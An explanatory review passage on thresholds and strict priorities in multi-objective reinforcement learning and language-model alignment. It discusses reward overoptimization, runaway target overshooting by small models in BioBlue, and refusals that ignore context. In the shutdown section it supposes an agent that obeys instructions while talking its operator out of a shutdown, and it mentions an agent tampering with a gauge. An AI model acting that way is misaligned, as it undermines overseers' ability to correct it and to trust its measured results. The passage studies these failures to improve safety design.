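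Running totals also multiply the number of states. One total with 101 possible values turns each state into 101 states, and three such totals turn it into about a million. Running totals are still hard to avoid. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) covers route planning in which one cost is measured at its worst point on the journey and others are added up along the way. Its algorithm must keep the worst cost so far in the state even while it works on one of the sums.

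With several thresholds, the designer can turn the task into a series of constrained problems, much as software solves a lexicographic goal programme. In the first, the agent has to find a policy that meets the most important threshold, in the second, one that meets the top two, and so on until it can't meet them all. If one policy can meet every threshold, their order doesn't matter. Seven thresholds take up to seven rounds of training, or three if the designer starts in the middle and halves the remaining range each time.

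### Slack and strict order

In 2015, Wray and colleagues replaced fixed thresholds with slack. A user might accept a trip up to 20% longer than the fastest possible one, instead of requiring arrival within 30 minutes. They proved that the method reaches the desired policy if the slack is small enough, but Tercan and Prabhu consider slack that small generally too tight to express what users want.

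Li and Czarnecki extended slack to neural networks, because a fixed threshold is hard to apply to estimates that are often inaccurate. Their simulated car learned to yield, change lanes and cross intersections, and then performed no worse on a ring road it had never encountered. They guarantee that each objective ends up within slack/(1 − γ) of the best attainable value. With γ = 0.99, a slack of 0.01 per decision allows a total loss of 1, which equals the difference between never crashing and certainly crashing if the penalty for a collision is 1.

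Slack doesn't solve the problem in the first maze either. The agent takes the detour only if the slack is at least 0.9 − 0.73 = 0.17, and it takes the last step to the goal only if the slack is below 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Both conditions can hold only if γ is below about 0.62, far lower than the usual values.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) returned to strict priorities, with only a tiny tolerance for ties. One family of its algorithms extends Q-learning and provably finds the best policy in small environments if the tolerance is smaller than any real difference between two actions, but users generally can't know in advance whether it is. The other family adjusts the policy directly and improves each objective more slowly than the one ranked above it. Neither family guarantees safety during training.

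They then made safety the first priority and reward the second, and compared their agents with three methods that learn under a constraint:

- **A cart that must stay in a safe region.** The agents that adjusted the policy directly avoided the unsafe region more aggressively and earned less reward than the Q-learning one.
- **A grid with unsafe squares and random slips.** The Q-learning agent was the safest of all and earned no reward. The other two lexicographic agents were about as safe as most of the constrained ones and earned the most.
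- **A busy road intersection.** Every agent crashed about as often as one that acted at random, but the agents still learned to collect more reward.

The safest agent in the grid did not reach the goal, as strict priority predicts when every route carries some risk. The other two agents had the same priorities but reached the goal, so the learning algorithm shaped the behaviour as much as the objective did.

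Skalse and colleagues say the agents in the intersection experiment failed gracefully, since they fell back on the second objective when the first was too hard. This is the wrong way for a safety device to fail, because a designer who ranked avoiding collisions first would probably prefer a car that stayed put to one that crossed more often and crashed as much as a random driver. Checking that performance rises during training would not reveal the problem.

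### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy gradient methods avoid the Bellman equation's assumption about the best continuation. They run the whole task, measure the totals, and change the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected total fastest, which mathematicians call the gradient. With several objectives, the gradients can conflict. Tercan and Prabhu's method handles this as follows:

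1. Find the most important objective that is still below its threshold, and take its gradient. If all are satisfied, take the gradient of the last objective.
2. Check the angle between this direction and the gradient of each more important objective. If the angle is greater than 90° − Δ, turn the direction until it fits.
3. Take a small step. If no direction fits them all, stop.

The margin Δ is there because a step at exactly 90° leaves a higher-priority objective unchanged only if the step is infinitely small. On a curved surface, a step of any finite size can lower that objective. In an optional variant, the agent may give up some of an objective that is comfortably above its threshold.

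Tercan and Prabhu tested their agent on two mazes of the kinds where thresholded Q-learning fails, training ten copies on each maze from different random starts. When the top objective was to avoid penalties along the way, seven of the ten copies learned policies that succeeded at least 90% of the time. When the top objective was to reach the goal and the second was to avoid bad tiles, only four did. The method works some of the time, but it isn't ready to enforce a safety priority if six of ten copies fall short on a small maze.

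The third test was a tree with five levels of left-or-right choices and six nutrients in the fruit at each end point. Thresholded Q-learning failed to find the fruit that matched the user's priorities, even though the task belonged to a class where it had worked before. The new method found it with a suitable Δ and failed with Δ = 0.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, tested this method and one of Skalse and colleagues' algorithms on a simulated navigation task. The agent had to stay on the map, keep out of an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. After a million steps of training, both older methods scored higher on reaching the goal but failed to keep out of the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to early training, when the agents concentrated on the goal and got stuck with a poor policy.

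The paper's own method also looks for a direction that doesn't harm the higher objectives, but at each update it picks at random how far down the list of priorities to work. This gives the high priorities a regular share of the training, and the agent completed all three tasks. Without the random choice, in a version with two goals, the agent did better on the less important goal than on the more important one. It had gathered most of its experience near the less important goal, so its estimates for the other were poor.

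Qiu and colleagues' method needs no thresholds by default, so the designer doesn't have to guess them, but no level of any objective counts as enough. Their evidence comes from variants of one two-dimensional map, so we don't yet know whether the method will do better elsewhere than its predecessors did.

### Thresholds as a safety device

Thresholded selection is still used despite these failures. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes agents that follow explicit norms. In the strict version, the agent first minimizes violations and then maximizes reward. In the thresholded version, the agent accepts every action whose estimate is high enough. The paper calls this version more controversial because the threshold may be somewhat arbitrary.

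Choosing a better attribute can make a threshold less arbitrary. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), Vamplew and colleagues treat an agent's impact on its surroundings as an objective separate from the task. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, summarizes their proposal as satisfying thresholds on the safety objectives first and maximizing performance second.

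"Potential-based" means that each state has a score, and the agent is penalized for the change in that score at each step. If the score measures how far the depot is from its original condition, moving a pallet out of the way incurs a penalty, and putting it back cancels that penalty. Without discounting, the penalties add up to the difference between the final and the original condition. This suggests a further advantage for thresholds, because the agent can work out its impact so far from the present state and doesn't need a running total to know how much more impact it is allowed.

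Pihlakas contributed a set of grid worlds based on homeostasis, the way a body keeps quantities such as food and water within a healthy range. In the simplest one, an agent loses points when its food level falls below a lower limit or rises above an upper one, which is an interval goal in goal programming. An agent that eats as much as it can therefore fails the test.

Other environments add further demands:

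- **Food and drink.** Each has its own range, and plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of the other.
- **Gold and silver.** The agent can collect both without limit, but it should balance them and must not neglect food and drink.
- **Food that regrows.** Regrowth slows as food becomes scarce and stops for good once none is left, so an agent that eats too fast ruins its own future.

The agent observes its internal food and water levels, so the state already includes what it has accumulated. Its penalty at each step depends on those levels, so the Bellman equation holds. An ordinary reinforcement learner can in principle handle these tasks if it maximizes a reward that includes the penalties for excess. Combining the scores is harder. Instead of a sharp threshold, Pihlakas prefers penalties that grow exponentially with the deviation, so that the agent can trade off small deviations but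 not large ones. The agent can still put some safety objectives ahead of performance while trading them off against one another, like goals on the same level of a lexicographic goal programme.

Pihlakas argues that specification gaming should not be possible in these environments, because the scoring combines several objectives and is concave, so more of any one thing brings diminishing returns. That is plausible in a simulation where the measured food level is always accurate. But this scoring would not stop an agent that could tamper with the gauge, just as the depot's targets did not rule out the plan with falsified deliveries.

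### Old failures and new ones

Two of these problems, both well known to goal programmers, don't come from learning over time. They would remain even if each agent had a complete list of plans with known totals. The agent that avoids all risk and earns nothing would still do so, because strictly requiring the greatest possible safety leaves the lower goals no influence, and thresholds would still be hard to choose.

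With such a list, though, an agent could not put off the last step forever, because a plan that never reaches the goal would have a total of zero. It also could not forget what it had earned in the morning. Its priorities would not affect which plans it knew about, unlike those of Qiu and colleagues' agent, which learned too little about its more important goal. Even the one-step learning problem in *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025), where an agent repeatedly tries options and ranks them by several objectives in strict order, avoids the first two failures because each choice stands alone.

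Learning also makes it harder to recognize an impossible target. A solver can prove that no solution of a linear programme meets a given set of targets. Tercan and Prabhu point out that when a learning agent keeps missing a threshold, it is very hard to know whether the threshold is impossible to meet or the agent just needs more training. The designer then has to decide whether to relax a safety threshold without knowing whether any policy can meet it.

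## How are targets and priorities used in language models?

Developers usually train a language model on a score that a second model has learned from human judgments, and that score is an imperfect proxy. They have put thresholds on such scores, during training and while a model writes its answers. They have also ranked the scores by priority, usually with harmlessness above helpfulness.

### Where a reward stops being useful

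Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with people comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher, and the language model then trains to raise its score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the chance that people prefer answer y to answer z:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(z) − R(y)))

Here R is the score, and a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance of being preferred. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. The comparisons therefore don't show which score is good enough, so a developer who wants a target has to find it some other way.

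A target is useful because quality can fall when training pushes the score too high. Measuring this effect carefully would require a great many human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's labels, then measured how the gold score changed as they optimized against the proxy.

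The model with three possible answers shows how a target can help. Suppose training finds the policy that stays closest to the original model while its average proxy reward reaches a target. Its answer frequencies are the original ones multiplied by e^(λR) and rescaled to add up to 1, with λ just large enough to reach the target.

| Target for average proxy reward | Share of bad answer C | Average acceptability |
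|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (no training) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.60 | 4% | 0.83 |
| 0.62 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 0.63 | 50% | 0.65 |
| 0.64 (the maximum) | 100% | 0.40 |

A target of 0.62 gives the best result in the table, but a target of 0.63 gives a worse result than no training. The proxy reward rises steadily down the table, so the drop can't be predicted from it.

### Training toward a threshold

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, looked for this turning point in a real model. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply matched a reference reply, and the other whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgment, they used an average of other measures of wording and diversity.

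When they trained on either reward alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They called the reward level at which the score peaked a proxy point. When they used both rewards together, the best pair of levels differed from the two proxy points, which they attributed to correlation between the rewards. A developer who tunes each target separately can therefore set both at the wrong level.

They then compared four ways of using the targets:

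| Objective | Result |
|---|---|
| Minimize the squared distance from both targets, with fixed weights | Worse than the two best methods |
| Maximize both rewards without exceeding either target | Unstable, and worse than the two best methods |
| Stay close to the original model and reach at least both targets | Among the two best |
| Stay close to the original model and hit both targets exactly | Slightly better still by the end of training |

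The first method is a goal programme with two-sided penalties, and it has the usual problem of choosing weights. The last two methods adjust the weights during training, raising a reward's weight while the reward is below its target and lowering it once the reward is above. In the last method, the weight can become negative, which pushes an excessive reward back down. In the other, the intent reward drifted past its proxy point, which may explain the small difference between the two methods.

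These two methods also choose sensibly among policies that meet the targets, by favoring the one closest to the original model. This is like choosing the depot plan closest to normal practice.

The targets had to be fairly accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered them by 10%, the model improved faster at first but leveled off at a lower score. When they raised the targets by 10%, training gave no weight to closeness to the original model and pushed the rewards beyond the point where they were useful. An unreachable target has the same effect in goal programming.

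Finding the targets normally took several training runs. A search that adjusted them during a single run also worked well, although it sometimes found a pair that was only locally best. Every version needed some access to the true evaluation, so a threshold reduces the need for good human judgment without removing it. The experiment used only two rewards and one small model.

Later work has addressed some gaps. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the method as a baseline with a reward model based on a language model. It repeats the search for the proxy point several times and keeps the most conservative result, a reasonable precaution when overshooting does more harm than stopping early. Standard proofs also guarantee only that the average of the policies during training converges, while a developer deploys the last one. *Provable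 Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives a method whose last policy provably converges.

Thresholds are one of several remedies for reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also lists stopping training early and keeping the model closer to its starting point. Early stopping is simpler, but it ends training on every reward at once, and different rewards can stop being useful at different times.

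### Thresholds while the model writes

Thresholds set during training are the same for every user. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, which instead applies thresholds while the model generates text, without changing its parameters. SITAlign maximizes one objective, such as helpfulness, and requires the others to reach set levels. The paper cites Simon's satisficing as its inspiration, although Simon's decision-maker would also have accepted a helpful enough answer instead of maximizing helpfulness.

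A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each one, SITAlign does the following:

1. It takes a short list of likely next tokens from the original model.
2. For each candidate, it estimates the final score on every objective by letting a baseline model finish the answer.
3. It calculates a weight λᵢ for each objective that has a threshold. The weight is zero if the answer is on course to exceed that threshold.
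4. It multiplies each token's original probability by e raised to the weighted sum of its estimated scores, divided by a constant that keeps the result close to the original model. It then draws the next token.

Computing the exact weights for every token would take too long, so step 3 approximates them. The answer may therefore miss a threshold it could have met.

SITAlign's threshold for harmlessness came from an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 20 answers to each test prompt. A reward model scored the answers between −36 and 0, and GPT-4 judged whether each was harmless. More than 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher were judged harmless, so −12 became the threshold. With it, SITAlign beat the best earlier method for combining objectives by 22.3% on helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good. With a threshold on humor instead,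 the advantage was about 10%.

These results support the idea that harmlessness need not be as high as possible, but the threshold is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Up to a tenth of the answers above −12 may still be harmful. Reward models are also trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so −12 may not mean the same for a question about medicine as for one about explosives. And the threshold applies to an average over possible next tokens, so an even chance between a continuation likely to score −2 and one likely to score −22 would pass. SITAlign checks again at the next token, but by then there may be few harmless ways to finish the sentence.

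Developers can build the same kind of objective into training. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) describes an algorithm that keeps secondary objectives above adjustable thresholds but, like SITAlign, still maximizes the main one. The algorithm works on models with billions of parameters.

### Holding a target for a hundred steps

A developer can also tell a language model what the target is. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether models stay on target over long runs. They replaced the grid worlds of Pihlakas's earlier work with plain text, so the models only had to read a few numbers and reply with amounts. After each step, the models saw the new levels and a reward that fell if a level was too high or too low.

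The tests used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten runs of 100 steps for each task:

- **One target.** The model had to keep one quantity near a set level despite random changes. Both models largely succeeded.
- **Two targets.** The quantities were independent, so the task was the same one twice over. Both models often did well at first and then kept increasing one quantity far beyond its target.
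- **Two goods with diminishing returns.** The model could collect at most 10 units per step, and a balanced mix paid best. Both models often ended up collecting only one good. A hint about balance helped a lot but didn't always prevent this.
- **A food supply that regrows.** One model harvested too little and the other too much, though neither failure was total.

In one run with two targets, GPT-4o mini was 287 units over the second target at step 28. It then added 10 more units, and soon 15, 20 and 25. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time and was 10,984 units over. In a run with two goods, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a balanced mix, but from step 11 it took 10 units of the first good and none of the second at almost every step.

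Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models fall back on unlimited maximization, perhaps because their training added up rewards linearly. In a linear sum, ten units of one good are worth as much as five units each of two goods, so a model can neglect one good without lowering its total. But the models weren't maximizing the reward they saw, because it fell as the overshoot grew. The steady increase of 5 units also looks more like continuing a pattern than maximizing, which would favor a huge amount at once. The researchers list this self-imitation as another explanation. It would call for a different remedy, such as showing the model less of its own history.

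The paper gives selected examples but no overall failure rates, so it shows that the drift happens but not how often. The researchers' post about the same tests, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety benchmarks*, adds that the models neglected the other target only sometimes. Much stronger models are now available, and these results are weak evidence of how they behave. The test is still worth repeating on any model that has to keep a quantity at a set level for a long time. The runs need to be long, because in one run with two targets the steady overshoot began only at step 42.

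### Training harmlessness before helpfulness

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained for helpfulness, for harmlessness, or for both. The models trained only for helpfulness did better when the right response was to answer rather than refuse. Those trained only for harmlessness did better on most safety tests and on tests designed to penalize answers that only seem helpful. The two objectives were in tension in models trained for both.

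Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, deal with the conflict by ranking the objectives. Their method, Self-Priority Alignment, uses no human labels:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt and scores each for harmlessness and helpfulness.
2. It uses the answers and scores to write an improved answer, and scores that too.
3. A filter drops the prompt unless the improved answer beats all the others on both scores. It also drops prompts whose scores vary too much or not at all.
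4. The method pairs up the remaining answers. The more harmless answer wins each pair, and helpfulness decides only if harmlessness is equal.
5. The model trains to make the winning answers more likely.

Huang and colleagues define priority alignment as reaching a safety threshold before improving helpfulness, but step 4 has no threshold. An answer that scores 10 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness beats one that scores 9 for both. With a threshold of 9 for harmlessness, the second answer would win. The model also assigns the scores itself, so a small error in the harmlessness score can override any difference in helpfulness.

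The training formula weakens the priority order because it weights each pair by the difference between the two answers' total scores. Suppose one answer scores 9 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness, and another scores 7 and 6. The first wins the pair, but both total 13, so the pair gets a weight of zero. The model learns nothing from this conflict, although the priority order should settle exactly this kind of case. Pairs that include the improved answer involve no conflict, because that answer is better on both scores.

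GPT-4o scored the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first two rows below come from training and testing on the same kind of prompt. For the last two, the model trained on the SafeRLHF prompts and faced new kinds:

| Test prompts | Harmlessness before and after | Helpfulness before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 9.62 → 9.90 | 5.23 → 7.14 |
| WildGuard | 8.22 → 8.85 | 6.09 → 6.22 |
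| JailbreakTrigger (new) | 9.07 → 9.80 | 4.99 → 6.35 |
| WildGuard (new) | 8.22 → 9.29 | 6.11 → 5.26 |

Both scores usually rose, which suggests that much of the benefit came from better answers rather than from the ranking. The last row does show a sacrifice of helpfulness. But a variant trained with a different formula raised both scores on the same prompts, to 9.57 and 6.25, so the priority order alone doesn't explain the loss.

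Weights were an unreliable alternative to ranking. In a method that combines separately trained models, raising the ratio of harmlessness to helpfulness from 7:3 to 8:2 lowered the harmlessness score from 9.80 to 9.30. A ratio of 9:1 matched the ranked method's harmlessness score of 9.90 but scored only 6.17 for helpfulness, compared with 7.14 for the ranked method.

### Does obeying a shutdown instruction need strict priority?

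Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that an agent must rank one instruction strictly above everything else: to shut down when its operator says so, and neither prevent nor cause a shutdown otherwise.

The argument starts with an agent that takes the value of its work and adds a bonus for obeying. The bonus has to depend on the instruction, because an agent that always valued being on would resist shutdown, and one that always valued being off would try to cause it.

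It is harder to choose the size of the bonus. Suppose the parcel depot's agent earns 1 point per parcel and 1,000 points for obeying. If ignoring a shutdown instruction lets it deliver 100 parcels a day, disobeying scores higher after ten days. A bonus of 10,000 only extends the limit to 100 days. An infinite bonus would always be enough, but then every obedient plan would have an infinite score, and the agent couldn't rank those plans by how many parcels they deliver. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a pair of scores, so that the agent compares obedience first and its work second, however many tasks there are.

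No finite bonus is certain to outweigh work whose value has no limit. But if the designer caps the credit for parcels at 5,000, a bonus of 5,001 is enough for an agent that knows what its actions will do. Capping credit at a target can therefore partly replace a strict priority.

Both methods have problems under uncertainty. With the capped credit, the agent would accept a 10% risk of failing to obey in return for 600 more parcels, because the risk lowers its expected score by only about 500 points. With strict priority, it would accept no extra risk, so it might never leave the depot.

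Benavoli and colleagues avoid this in their model by making obedience a yes or no that the agent controls. All obedient plans tie on obedience, so the agent chooses among them by the quality of the work. They acknowledge that vaguer rules can still cause the problem. A strict ban on killing, for example, might stop a robot from driving at all, since every trip carries some risk. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as a pilot does when an autopilot switches off.

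That defense works if the top priority is about the agent's own actions, such as never disabling the switch, rather than the probability that a shutdown succeeds. A designer who cares about that probability can set a threshold for it instead.

Strict priority also doesn't stop the agent from trying to influence which instruction it receives. The agent gets the full score for obedience whether it obeys "shut down" or "carry on". If it plans ahead with the same scores, its preference between the two instructions depends on the second priority, delivering parcels, and it can deliver more if it stays on. It could therefore gain by talking the operator out of a shutdown while still obeying every instruction it receives. The model doesn't cover this case because it takes the instruction as given.

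Learning the order of priorities from examples is difficult too. If the training data don't record which instruction the operator gave, the agent learns whichever outcome people chose more often, and so tends either to resist shutdown or to cause it. Benavoli and colleagues suggest building in the top priority and learning only the value of the work.

### Deciding which rules are strict

Benavoli and colleagues would extend strict priority to other instructions. A system prompt, in which a developer sets general rules for a model, would always rank above a user's request. A written ranking like this is easy to state, but someone still has to interpret it, for example by deciding whether a particular answer about medication violates the instruction "Be harmless".

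A fixed order of priorities can also stop being justified when the situation changes. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) examines how models respond when new information changes what they should do. Models sometimes accepted the new information but still rejected an action, citing a rule that applied regardless of context. In other responses, they treated the information as made up. Such distrust is sometimes reasonable, because a user may invent an emergency to get round a rule, but the same rigidity also makes models ignore true information.

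In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) propose that a system work out which objectives apply, and which are hard constraints, before it optimizes anything. For example, privacy might be irrelevant to a question about algebra but a hard constraint in one about a patient's records. They think a single score is adequate when objectives are measurable, stable and open to trade-offs, as in code that has to pass tests. In other cases, they think the system should also be able to ask a question, refuse, or pass the matter to a person.

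This is more flexible than a fixed order, but much of the risk now comes from the first step. If the system wrongly classifies privacy as a mere preference, a helpful enough answer can outweigh it. An agent that gains from loose constraints also shouldn't choose its own constraints, for the same reason it shouldn't decide when to lower its own safety threshold.

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, support strict priorities for rules that should never be overridden, but argue that a ranking fails when used alone. In their example, a hospital's compliance lead wants a quick briefing about a suspected leak of a spreadsheet. Ranking privacy above speed doesn't show whether the person is authorized or whether a leak occurred, so the system has to ask. Bao and colleagues tested four models on 91 such cases and rated only 13.7% of the responses as handling the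 conflict, disagreement or missing information properly. They wrote the cases to illustrate the problem, so the figure doesn't estimate how models perform in ordinary use.

A more basic criticism, made in *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026), is that a system built to optimize can't treat any rule as absolute, because it turns rules into weights and trades them off against other considerations. This is plausible for a model that has only learned a priority order from examples, as in Self-Priority Alignment. It is less convincing for a separate filter that discards every answer it classifies as harmful, however helpful the answer is.

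The filter's mistakes can cause more harm when the system picks the answer with the highest helpfulness score than when it picks at random from the answers that pass. Suppose a model drafts 100 answers, 5 of them harmful, and the filter passes all the harmless ones and has a 90% chance of catching each harmful one, independently of the rest. At least one harmful answer gets through 41% of the time. If harmful answers score highest, the system gives a harmful answer 41% of the time when it picks the top scorer, compared with about 0.5% when it picks at random.
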